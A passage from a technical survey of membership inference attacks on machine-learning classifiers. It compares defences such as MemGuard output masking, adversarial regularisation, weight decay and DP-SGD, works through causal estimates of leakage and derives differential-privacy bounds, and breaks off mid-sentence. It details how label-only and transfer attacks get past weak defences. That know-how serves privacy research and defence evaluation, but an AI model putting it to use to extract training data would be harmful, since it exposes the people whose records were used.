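Li and Zhang found the same contrast. On CIFAR-10, MemGuard cut the AUC of a confidence attack from 86.6% to 51.5% but left the boundary attack at 87.5%. On photographs of faces, the confidence attack fell from 75.5% to 51.3%, and the boundary attack stayed at 86.2%.

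These averages may overstate how well label-only attacks work. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) argues that earlier tests did this, especially on overfitted models, because some non-members lie as far from the decision boundary as members do. As with a loss threshold, a good average can come mostly from recognising non-members. If this is right, an attacker could confidently identify fewer members than the averages suggest, but MemGuard would still not protect against these attacks, because it does not change the predicted labels.

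### The case for masking

MemGuard needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a model already in use. Jia and colleagues argue that losing even 1% of correct predictions may be unacceptable in finance or healthcare, and MemGuard loses none. The defences that clearly weakened label-only attacks, very strong weight decay and differentially private training, considerably reduced accuracy in both sets of experiments.

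Masking also makes attacks more expensive. With one query per record, an attacker can use an undefended model's confidences, but can only check whether a masked model's prediction is correct. This lowers the attack's accuracy from 86.1% to 67.1% on the shopping data and from 92.6% to 72.1% on the location data. To do better, the attacker needs many queries. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack took about 2,500 queries per record, costing about $0.25, to match the confidence attack. At that rate, testing 10,000 people would take 25 million queries and cost $2,500, and a provider might notice so many near-identical inputs.

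Limiting queries gives weak protection, though. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* points out that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. With only 131 queries per record, Li and Zhang's boundary attack reached an AUC of 82% on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model and 93% on the CIFAR-100 one. *OSLO* (2024) introduced a label-only attack that needs one query.

Li and Zhang's transfer attack computes a record's loss on a shadow model, without querying the target about that record. The attacker uses the target to label a separate dataset, then trains the shadow model on those labels. A low loss suggests membership, because the shadow model reproduces some of the target's behaviour. On the CIFAR-10 model they tested with MemGuard, this attack had an AUC of 75.0%, compared with 70.5% for correctness alone. On faces, it barely improved on correctness alone, perhaps because the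 attacker had less data for training the shadow model.

### Adversarial regularisation

MemGuard leaves the model alone, so it can't reduce the accuracy gap. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, change the model itself. While the model f learns to classify, a second network h learns to recognise its members. For each record, h receives the correct label and f's confidences and returns a probability of membership. Its success, called the gain, is

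G(h) = ½ × (average of log h over members) + ½ × (average of log(1 − h) over non-members)

The gain is 0 for a perfect attacker and −0.69 for one that always answers 0.5. Training then solves a minimax problem, in which one network minimises what the other maximises:

minimise over f: L(f) + λ × [maximum over h of G(h)]

where L(f) is the average loss on the training records and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The inner maximum is the gain of the strongest attacker against the current model. The outer minimum is the model that best combines a low loss with a low gain for that attacker. In practice, the two networks take turns:

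1. Draw a batch of training records and a batch of non-members from a separate reference set, and adjust h to tell f's outputs on them apart. Repeat this several times.
2. Draw a fresh batch of training records and adjust f to lower its loss plus λ log h. This makes f better at classifying those records and makes h less sure that they are members.
3. Return to step 1 until training ends.

In theory, if both networks are flexible enough and training reaches the optimum, f's outputs have the same distribution for members and non-members, and no attack on them can do better than guessing. The accuracy gap would then disappear, because whether a prediction is correct depends only on the confidences and the correct label, and h receives both. Any remaining gap means training has not reached that optimum.

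Nasr and colleagues varied λ on the shopping records. The last column below is the accuracy of a correctness-only attack, calculated from the training and test accuracies:

| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Reported attack accuracy | Correctness-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80.1% | 19.9 | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 78.3% | 20.4 | 57.0% | 60.2% |
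| 2 | 96.7% | 77.4% | 19.3 | 55.0% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 15.7 | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 6.2 | 50.6% | 53.1% |

With λ = 1, the reported attack accuracy fell by more than ten points while the accuracy gap widened slightly, so adversarial regularisation acted much like output masking at that strength. Stronger penalties did change what the model learned from its members. With λ = 10, the gap fell to 6.2 points, but test accuracy fell by ten points. Most of the gap remained at λ = 3, the setting that Nasr and colleagues used for their main results. On the hospital data, the gap shrank much more, from 29.7 points to 7.5, and test accuracy fell from 51.9% to 47.5%.

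Part of the difference between the last two columns arises because Nasr and colleagues measured attack accuracy as the average probability that h gives to the right answer. If h always gave the right answer a probability of 52%, it would score 52%, even though an attacker who guessed whichever answer h rated more likely would always be right. On this measure, the best possible attack using only whether the model's prediction is correct would score 52.3% at λ = 3, close to the reported 51.8%.

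The simulated attacker was sometimes weak even on this measure, and a defence tested against a weak attacker can look successful without having any effect. On one undefended CIFAR-100 network with 99% training accuracy and 44.7% test accuracy, the attack scored only 53.2%, while the best attack using only whether each prediction was correct would score 68%.

In the same experiments, a weight decay penalty of 0.001 narrowed the gap on the shopping data to 4.7 points and raised test accuracy to 81.3%, but h still scored 60%. Weight decay removed most of the signal in the labels but left one in the confidences. Adversarial regularisation at λ = 3 had nearly the opposite effect, suppressing the signal in the confidences while leaving most of the signal in the labels.

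The defence also needs many non-member records that the model could otherwise have trained on. With 20,000 training records, the attack reached 59.2% with a reference set of 1,000 non-members and 51.6% with one of 20,000.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* tested adversarial regularisation on a network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. At settings where the confidence attack came within three percentage points of guessing, label-only attacks did much better, because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly narrowed. The defence had some effect, since label-only attacks beat the correctness-only attack by at most three points. But at settings strong enough to stop label-only attacks, it reduced test accuracy more than other defences did. To check for masking, the paper suggests comparing an attack on the defended model's confidences with the correctness-only attack. If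 the confidence attack does much worse, the defence has probably hidden the signal rather than removed it.

### Testing both defences again

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, retested both defences without a neural network as the attacker. They computed simple scores from the model's outputs, such as whether the prediction was right, how confident the model was in the correct class, and entropy, which measures how evenly the confidence is spread over the classes. Ordinary entropy can be equally low for a confident mistake and a confident correct answer, although a mistake suggests a non-member, so they devised a version that takes the correct label into account. They used shadow models to set a separate threshold for each class.

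| Defence | Data | Attack accuracy reported by its developers | Song and Mittal's attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Shopping records | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Texas hospital records | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location records | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas hospital records | 50.3% | 74.2% |

The MemGuard results almost exactly match the attack accuracies expected from the accuracy gap, which are 69.8% for the location records and 74.2% for the hospital records. Correctness alone could therefore account for nearly all of this leakage. With the model accuracies that Nasr and colleagues reported for adversarial regularisation, a correctness-only attack would score 57.9% on the shopping records and 53.8% on the hospital records. If Song and Mittal's models had similar accuracies, the hospital model's confidences still contained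 information about membership that the simulated attacker had missed.

Song and Mittal also found that adversarial regularisation protected members no better than early stopping, which needs no attack model or reference set. They criticised the MemGuard tests for leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence, although Jia and colleagues had included two. Both still relied on a neural network that took the confidences as input.

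### Explanations as another output

In medicine and lending, a service may return explanations of its predictions as well as labels and confidences, usually by scoring how much each feature or pixel contributed. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 explanation methods reveal membership in image classifiers' training data. Their attacker trains a shadow model, generates explanations for its members and for non-members, and trains an attack classifier on the explanations alone, so masking the confidences would not affect the attack.

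On CIFAR-100, the attack found 16.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate when it used integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up how the prediction responds to each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. The attack found 18.0% when it used GradCAM++, which highlights the image regions that most influenced the prediction.

Ben Hmida and colleagues then retrained the CIFAR-100 model, raising its test accuracy from 45% to 80%. They report that attack performance fell by only 0.2% on average, and conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods rather than poor generalisation. However, their results for seven individual methods show a larger average fall of about 2.1 percentage points. Most of that comes from GradCAM++, where the share of members the attack found dropped from 18.0% to 6.1%. The average fall for the other six was about half a point,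 so better generalisation did little to stop most versions of the attack.

How much of this signal reflects membership is less certain. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the attack classifier on members from one distribution and non-members from another. When they drew both from the same distribution on CIFAR-10, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The attack's higher scores in the original setup may therefore partly come from detecting differences between the two distributions. In the main experiments, the attacker also trained the shadow model on some of the target's own training records. With separate records, the attack on CIFAR-10 still found between 0.9% and 9.0% of members, depending on the explanation method.

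The same team reduced the leakage by altering the explanations. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that revealed less. For the others, they capped extreme scores, set small ones to zero and added random noise. The share of members found through saliency maps, which score each pixel by how strongly it affects the prediction, fell from 5.2% to 0.06% on CIFAR-10. Like MemGuard, these changes have no guarantee against other attacks, and the team chose the settings by running their own attack.

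## Which causes survive weight decay and output noise

Weight decay and MemGuard both leave some leakage, but comparing an attack's success before and after a defence doesn't explain why, because a defence changes several properties of a model at once and any of them could account for the result. Baluta and colleagues tried to separate these properties by estimating how strongly each one affects attack accuracy, before and after each defence. With weight decay, the effect of variance on non-members shrank a lot, while the effects of the accuracy gap and the centroid distance changed little for most attacks.

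### Average treatment effects and confounding

The average treatment effect of a drug is the difference between patients' health with the drug and their health without it, averaged over all patients. Nobody can observe both for the same patient, so a trial gives the drug to a random half and compares the two groups' averages.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the standard test of an attack as a trial of this kind. For each record, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether to add it to the training data, trains a model and computes the attack's score. The treatment is adding the record, and the outcome is the score. If Y(1) is the score when the model trains on the record and Y(0) is the score when it does not, then

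average treatment effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

If the score is 1 for the answer "member" and 0 for "non-member", the average of Y(1) is the true-positive rate and the average of Y(0) is the false-positive rate. Their difference, the average treatment effect, is the membership advantage.

Without the coin toss, a third factor, called a confounder, may influence both the treatment and the outcome. Even and colleagues created one on purpose with CIFAR-10 images by making their members 90% clean and 10% noisy, and their non-members the reverse. Noisy images tend to have higher losses whether or not the model trained on them, so a loss attack appeared to have an AUC of 72%.

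To correct this, they gave more weight to the non-members that most resembled members. If π is the probability that an image of a given kind is a member, each non-member of that kind gets a weight of π / (1 − π). With equal numbers of members and non-members, this is 9 for a clean image and 1/9 for a noisy one, so the weighted non-members are 90% clean and 10% noisy. In the experiment, a classifier estimated π from the images. The corrected AUC was 63%, close to the 65% that Even and colleagues measured with non-members drawn from the same mixture as the members.

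An evaluator can randomly choose whether a record goes into the training data, but nobody can directly set a network's accuracy gap to 10 or 30 points. A developer can only change the design, the data or the training method, and each of these also changes other properties. Baluta and colleagues therefore had to estimate the gap's effect from networks they had already trained, adjusting for confounders.

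### How a correlation can reverse

When Baluta and colleagues pooled two network designs, attack accuracy rose with the accuracy gap, although it fell within each design. Four invented networks show how both can be true:

| Network | Accuracy gap (points) | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, small | 10 | 60% |
| Design A, large | 20 | 57% |
| Design B, small | 40 | 75% |
| Design B, large | 50 | 72% |

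In a straight-line fit to all four networks, attack accuracy rises by 0.42 percentage points for every point of gap. Within either design, it falls by 0.3 points for every point of gap. Design B has wider gaps and, for some other reason, more leakage, so the design is a confounder. A developer who relied on the overall line would expect a narrower gap to reduce leakage, but within either design leakage rises as the gap narrows.

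The usual remedy is to compare networks that share the same value of the confounder, and then average the comparisons:

adjusted attack accuracy at gap g = Σ P(z) × (average attack accuracy of networks with gap g and confounder value z)

where P(z) is the share of networks with confounder value z. When Baluta and colleagues ignored confounders, they estimated the effect of the accuracy gap on attack accuracy at 0.47. Adjusting for the confounders lowered the estimate to 0.30, so more than a third of the apparent effect came from other factors. The adjusted effect is still positive, whereas the trend within each design was negative, so the answer depends heavily on which variables the analyst holds fixed.

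Adjustment also needs comparable networks. In the invented data, no network of design A has a gap of 40 points, so the formula has nothing to average there. An analyst can fit a straight line to design A and extend it to 40, but the answer then depends on assuming the trend stays linear that far.

### The causal graph

An analyst decides what to hold fixed by drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. In Baluta and colleagues' graphs, training choices such as the size of the network affect the bias and variance of its predictions, on both members and non-members. Bias and variance affect the accuracy gap and the centroid distance, which in turn affect the attack.

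Some variables lie on the path between a cause and its outcome, and holding these fixed hides part of the effect. Suppose that, for each unit of variance, the accuracy gap rises by 0.5 and the centroid distance by 0.4. Suppose also that attack accuracy rises by 0.3 for each unit of gap, by 0.25 for each unit of centroid distance, and by 0.1 for each unit of variance directly. If all these relations are straight lines, the total effect of variance is

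0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35

An analyst who held the gap fixed would find that variance has an effect of only 0.20. The effects of different causes also overlap. Here, 0.15 of the effect of variance passes through the gap, so adding the effects of variance and the gap would count that 0.15 twice.

Baluta and colleagues model each variable as a linear function of its direct causes, as in the example. Their causal models had a predictive power of 0.90, meaning that the predictions often matched experiments that had not been used to build the models. This does not prove that the arrows in the models are right, because a confounded correlation can also predict results for new networks well if they come from the same range of designs as the networks used to build the models.

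### Six attacks and two penalties

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained each network on 1,000 or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or another standard collection. Some networks minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and others squared error. The weight-decay rates were 0.0005 and 0.005. The public code includes separate attack results for each rate, after 400 and 500 passes over the data.

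They ran six attacks. One compares a record's loss with a threshold, and another is Shokri and colleagues' attack, which uses many shadow models. The other four train a single shadow model, as Salem and colleagues did. These four differ in whether the attack model receives all the confidences or only the top three, and in whether it also receives the correct label.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, the estimated effects on attack accuracy include these:

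| Cause | Attack | Before weight decay | After weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on non-members | Single shadow model (one version) | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Variance on non-members | Many shadow models | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy gap | Many shadow models | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy gap | Single shadow model, top three confidences | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Centroid distance | Single shadow model, top three confidences | 0.27 | 0.24 |

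Variance on non-members had the largest effects before weight decay. With weight decay, these effects fell by 81% for the single-shadow attack and 48% for the attack with many shadow models. The effect of centroid distance fell by about a tenth, and the effect of the accuracy gap did not fall for either attack shown.

Under MemGuard, all three causes still had some effect on the top-three attack. The effects were 0.17 for variance on non-members, 0.08 for the accuracy gap and 0.14 for centroid distance. The last two were about half of what they were without a defence.

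### Squared error

Networks trained with squared error showed a different pattern, so the table does not describe classifiers in general. The two patterns are hard to compare, partly because variance is defined somewhat differently under the two losses. For the earlier pair of networks that gave the correct class confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, squared error gave a bias of 0.18 and a variance of 0.08. Their average cross-entropy is 0.40. The usual way to split it averages the logarithms of the confidences instead of the confidences themselves, and gives a bias of 0.29 and a variance of 0.11. The effects per unit of variance are therefore not directly comparable.

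The two losses also treat difficult members differently. If a network with two classes gives a member's correct class a confidence of only 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the score of that class up with a force of 0.99. For squared error, the force is

4p(1 − p)²

where p is the confidence in the correct class, and this comes to 0.04. Cross-entropy therefore pushes about 25 times as hard to fit the member. It also pushes harder on members that the network already classifies confidently. At a confidence of 0.99, the forces are 0.01 and 0.0004. A network trained with squared error may therefore leave some unusual members poorly fitted and be less extreme on the rest, which would change how variance and the accuracy gap appear in its outputs. Baluta and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism, so it is only a possible explanation.

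### Why the gap and centroid distance persist

Weight decay makes a network's predictions depend less on which training sample it received, but the predictions can still be consistently wrong. Bias on non-members measures this error and contributes to both the accuracy gap and the centroid distance.

Suppose the correct label for images of one class is (1, 0), and each network gives exactly this output for every member. Without weight decay, half of the networks trained on different samples output (0.8, 0.2) for a certain new image, and the other half output (0, 1). With weight decay, they all output (0.4, 0.6), the average of those two outputs.

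| Property | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the new image | 0.32 | 0 |
| Bias on the new image | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Networks that classify the new image correctly | 50% | 0% |
| Average distance between its output and a member's | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Weight decay has removed all the variance without changing the bias or the average distance from members. It has also made correct predictions rarer, because the networks that used to be right by chance now make the same wrong prediction as the majority. For a new image that networks classify correctly on average, lower variance makes correct predictions more common and narrows the accuracy gap. The net effect depends on how many images of each kind there are, and on how much bias the penalty adds by preventing the network from fitting real patterns.

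The statistical evidence for this account is weaker than the arithmetic. The estimated effects of non-member bias were significant before weight decay and under MemGuard, but after weight decay they were unstable, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.95. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call an estimate significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Bias must still contribute to errors on non-members, but the estimates are not a reliable measure of how much it affected the attacks after weight decay.

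### Sensitivity and the amount of leakage

The effects in the table are slopes. They estimate how much attack accuracy would change if a cause changed by one unit, and do not measure how large the cause is or how much the network leaks. If attack accuracy and the accuracy gap are both expressed as fractions, a slope of 0.29 means narrowing the gap from 0.40 to 0.10 would lower attack accuracy by about 0.09. If weight decay had already narrowed the gap to 0.01, closing it completely would lower attack accuracy by only about 0.003.

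A small slope does not prove that a network is safe either. MemGuard leaves the accuracy gap as wide as before, and the slope for the top-three attack fell only because that attack could no longer exploit the gap as well. For a correctness-only attack, the slope is exactly 0.5 with or without MemGuard.

Khalil and colleagues measured leakage itself at the same two weight-decay rates, and at one in between. They attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on shopping records, using the loss and the entropy of the outputs. The last column subtracts the accuracy gap, which is the advantage of a correctness-only attack, from the advantage that Khalil and colleagues measured:

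| Data | Defence | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Membership advantage | Advantage beyond the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.9% | 12.1 | 22.1% | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay 0.0005 | 91.5% | 8.5 | 19.1% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay 0.001 | 89.6% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay 0.005 | 59.7% | 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Shopping records | None | 87.5% | 10.2 | 13.9% | 3.6 |
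| Shopping records | Weight decay 0.0005 | 89.3% | 5.6 | 7.3% | 1.7 |
| Shopping records | Weight decay 0.001 | 88.4% | 4.3 | 4.9% | 0.6 |
| Shopping records | Weight decay 0.005 | 76.2% | 1.6 | 1.7% | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the two weaker penalties lowered the advantage by about as much as they narrowed the gap. The advantage beyond the gap stayed at about 10 points, probably because the network still classified over 99.9% of its training images correctly and remained very confident about them. On the shopping records, the same penalties reduced both the gap and the advantage beyond it, and also improved test accuracy.

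The strongest penalty removed nearly all the measured leakage on both datasets. This is consistent with Baluta and colleagues' results, because an attack can be as sensitive to the accuracy gap as before and still have little success when hardly any gap is left. But on CIFAR-10, the penalty also lowered test accuracy by 28 percentage points and training accuracy to 60.4%, so the network had stopped learning much of what distinguishes the classes. The networks, training sets and optimisers in the two studies may differ enough that the same weight decay rate has a stronger effect in one than in the other.

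Khalil and colleagues also combined the 0.0005 penalty with dropout on CIFAR-10. When they switched off 25% of the units at each training step, the attack's advantage fell to 15.4%, with an accuracy gap of 8.1 points. When they switched off 50%, the advantage fell to 7.5%, with a gap of 7.1 points and a test accuracy of 84.9%. At 50%, the attack did little better than checking whether the prediction was correct. Dropout had removed almost all the extra information in the confidences, so the remaining advantage came almost entirely from the accuracy gap.

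### How far the causal estimates reach

Baluta and colleagues used small training sets, the largest a tenth the size of the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. A network can fit 1,000 images almost completely while learning little about the classes, which produces wide gaps and high variance. With more data, each record has less influence on the model, so the effects of variance and of the gap could differ from those in the table, and their order could change.

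Another limitation is that the linear models cannot represent curved relationships. If attack accuracy rose with the square of the variance, the slope at a variance of 0.1 would be a quarter of the slope at 0.4. Weight decay would then seem to make the attack less sensitive to variance when it had only moved the networks to a flatter part of the same curve. Attack accuracy must also level off as it approaches 100%, so slopes from badly overfitted networks may not hold for less overfitted ones.

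Baluta and colleagues measured only average attack accuracy, and their six attacks do not include LiRA. Their estimates therefore cannot show whether weight decay leaves a few records that LiRA can confidently identify as members, and lower variance can even strengthen that identification.

The MemGuard results come from only six defended networks. If each network counted as one observation, an equation with three causes and a constant would require estimating four numbers from six observations, which leaves very little information for judging how accurate the estimates are. The halving of two effects under MemGuard is therefore suggestive at best.

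The effect of centroid distance also does not survive weight decay in every attack. Baluta and colleagues write that weight decay leaves it unchanged, but in their detailed results for the single-shadow attack with labels, it goes from −0.29 to 0. Before weight decay, a larger distance between the outputs of members and non-members went with lower accuracy for this attack, and afterwards it made no difference. The effect did persist for the top-three attack, so the finding holds for only some of the six attacks. The claim about the accuracy gap has better support, because a correctness-only attack will always benefit from a gap.

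Baluta and colleagues did not test differentially private training, so their estimates do not show which causes it would weaken.

### Later evidence

Even and colleagues call Baluta and colleagues' study orthogonal to their own because the two estimate the effects of different treatments, and they neither confirm nor dispute its findings. Even and colleagues measure average memorisation by how much adding a record changes an attack's score, while Baluta and colleagues ask which properties of the model make that change easier to detect. Repeating Even and colleagues' causal estimate at several weight-decay rates could show how much memorisation the penalty removes, but not whether the remaining signal comes through the accuracy gap, variance or centroid distance.

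Experiments that change one training setting at a time give more direct evidence about the gap than a comparison of unrelated networks. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* used the same 18-layer network for CIFAR-100 and changed only the labels. In one version, a random 10% of the training labels were wrong. Another version used broad classes, such as "fish", in place of the 100 specific ones. The attack in the table is the corrected-entropy attack of Song and Mittal, with its thresholds set using the true membership labels:

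| Training labels | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Attack accuracy | Correctness-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.6 | 1.68 | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| 10% wrong | 50.5 | 2.76 | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| Broad classes | 25.4 | 1.18 | 74.7% | 62.7% |

When some labels were wrong, attack accuracy rose by 0.43 percentage points for each point the accuracy gap widened. When the classes were broad, it fell by 0.60 for each point the gap narrowed. Both figures are near the 0.5 expected from an attack that uses only whether each prediction is correct. This supports the view that the accuracy gap affects the attack, but the experiment did not isolate that effect. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising the record, which may expose the record for reasons other than the gap. Broad classes also give the attacker fewer confidence values to use.

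The same framework compared a 50-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with one first trained on a larger image collection. Pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap from 38.0 to 18.5 points and the loss gap from 1.85 to 0.25. The accuracy of the corrected-entropy attack fell from 82.3% to 58.2%. But the accuracy of an attack that predicts a separate threshold for each image fell only from 81.1% to 72.6%, well above the 59.3% that a correctness-only attack would score. Like the results of Baluta and colleagues, these results show that a change in training can affect one attack much more than another, so a defence that seems to remove a cause may only have stopped the tested attack from using it.

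The choice of attack also affects which individual records appear most vulnerable. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* derives leverage-based scores for neural networks. These scores match the records identified by LiRA as most vulnerable more closely than they match those identified by RMIA or by attacks that use a trained classifier.

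## How differentially private training limits membership inference

Researchers tested the defences described so far by attacking them, but a new attack could always reveal leakage that earlier ones missed. Differentially private training mathematically limits how well any attack can work, including attacks not yet invented. The developer can calculate this limit before training starts. A strict limit requires a lot of noise, which makes models less accurate, while a loose limit may rule out almost nothing.

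### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of a finished model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records and in any added noise, so the same data can lead to many different models. Let A(D) be the model that procedure A produces from dataset D, and call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible models,

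P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differentially private training, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that 2% of the models trained without a patient's file are more than 99% confident about it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 5.4% of the models trained with the file can be that confident.

The allowance δ permits rare but complete failures. A procedure that publishes each record with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 0.00001, it would publish one record on average. A developer therefore needs a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

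"Differ in a single record" has two common meanings. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares datasets of equal size in which one record replaces another. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) compares a dataset with the same dataset plus one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a procedure with δ = 0 and ε = 1 for adding or removing a record may have an ε of up to 2 for replacing one. Values of ε are comparable only if they use the same meaning.

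The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every training record except the one being tested. It protects one record at a time, so it weakens when several related records are in the training data.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes gradient descent on batches of records as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
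2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to each coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. After the last step, use a program called a privacy accountant to work out the total ε for a chosen δ.

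The table shows one training step for a model with two weights and a batch of four records, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| Sum | (2.7, 4.1) | | (0.3, 0.9) |

Suppose the random noise is (0.5, −1.1). The noisy sum is then (0.8, −0.2), and dividing it by four gives (0.2, −0.05). With a step size of 0.1, the update changes the weights from (1, 2) to (0.98, 2.005).

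Before clipping, record 1 dominated the sum. After clipping, leaving it out would move the sum by a distance of 1, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who saw this noisy sum and knew the other three records would have to decide which of two bell curves it came from, with centres one standard deviation apart. The best attack would be right 69% of the time.

Weight decay can strengthen LiRA by shrinking the spread of the model's outputs proportionally more than the shift that a record causes. In DP-SGD, by contrast, clipping caps how far one record can shift the gradient sum at each step, and the developer sets the noise in proportion to that cap.

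The simplest way to account for many steps is to add up their values of ε, so ten steps with ε = 0.1 give a total of 1. More precise privacy accounting methods give smaller totals, partly because each record is in only some of the batches and the attacker doesn't know which. These totals depend on how the developer forms the batches. Most analyses assume Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with a fixed probability, but ordinary training loops use every record once in each pass through the data. An ε calculated for one sampling method may not hold for another.

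Ertan and van Dijk list further conditions for their analysis. The developer must fix the learning rate, the number of steps and all other settings without looking at the private data. Every step must add noise, even if its batch is empty. The network can't use batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values using the rest of the batch, because one record could then change the gradients of the others and clipping would no longer cap its influence.

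### The limit on every attack

For a given record, an attack answers "member" for some possible models and "non-member" for the rest. Let S be the set of models for which it answers "member". The true-positive rate is the probability that training with the record produces a model in S, and the false-positive rate is the probability that training without it does. Putting these two probabilities into the definition gives a result that Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, prove as a lemma:

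TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the models for which the attack answers "non-member":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

With δ = 0, these two inequalities limit the membership advantage, TPR − FPR. The first keeps it below (e^ε − 1) × FPR, which rises with the false-positive rate. The second keeps it below (1 − e^−ε) × (1 − FPR), which falls. The two limits meet where FPR = 1 / (1 + e^ε), so no attack can have an advantage above

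(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

This is equivalent to Lowy and colleagues' limit on attack accuracy, 1 / (1 + e^−ε). The table shows the limits for different values of ε when δ = 0. The last column gives the greatest possible precision if one candidate in ten is a member.

| ε | Attack accuracy | Advantage | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.11% | 10.9% |
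| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.27% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.74% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A δ of 0.00001 would raise the first three limits by at most 0.001 percentage points. An ε of 1 allows fairly high average accuracy but almost no confident identification, while an ε of 8 allows nearly perfect attacks. With δ = 0 and ε below about 5.1, no attack can reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require.

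These limits also apply to the correctness-only attack, whose advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Averaged over training runs, this gap therefore can't exceed tanh(ε/2). At ε = 1, the gap can still be up to 46 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points, a developer would need an ε of about 0.1.

Similar reasoning shows that differentially private training also limits the other differences between members and non-members. If the loss can never exceed B, the average loss gap is at most B × tanh(ε/2). If each record's outputs are first averaged over training runs, the distance between the averages for members and non-members is at most √2 × tanh(ε/2). At ε = 1 this bound is 0.65, while the maximum possible distance is 1.41. A small ε therefore limits the accuracy gap and the distance between outputs, the two causes that remained after weight decay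 in Baluta and colleagues' experiments, but a large ε guarantees almost nothing about either.

### Calculating the limit from the noise

In October 2026, Ertan and van Dijk published a formula that limits attack accuracy directly, without first calculating ε. It applies to random allocation, in which each record goes to one randomly chosen step in every epoch. With M steps per epoch, E epochs and noise multiplier σ,

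attack accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼ √[(1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1]

For σ = 1, 100 steps per epoch and 10 epochs, the calculation is:

1. e^(1/σ²) − 1 = 1.718. This measures how much one step would reveal if the attacker knew that it used the record.
2. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0172, because the attacker doesn't know which of the 100 steps used the record.
3. Raising 1.0172 to the tenth power, for ten epochs, gives 1.186.
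4. Subtracting 1, taking the square root and dividing by 4 gives 0.108.

No attack can therefore be right more than 60.8% of the time. A whole run of 1,000 steps reveals less than the single step in the earlier example, where the best attack was right 69% of the time. That single step revealed more because the attacker knew the record would be in the batch if it was a member.

The formula comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the noisy sums are with and without the record. For a single step, this ratio averages 1 when the record is absent, and its variance is e^(1/σ²) − 1. The ratio for an epoch is the average of M single-step ratios, so its variance is the single-step variance divided by M. The final ratio is the product of the epoch ratios, and 1 plus its variance is the product of 1 plus the variance for each epoch. The best possible advantage is half the average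 distance of the final ratio from 1, which can't exceed half the ratio's standard deviation.

Changing one setting at a time has these effects:

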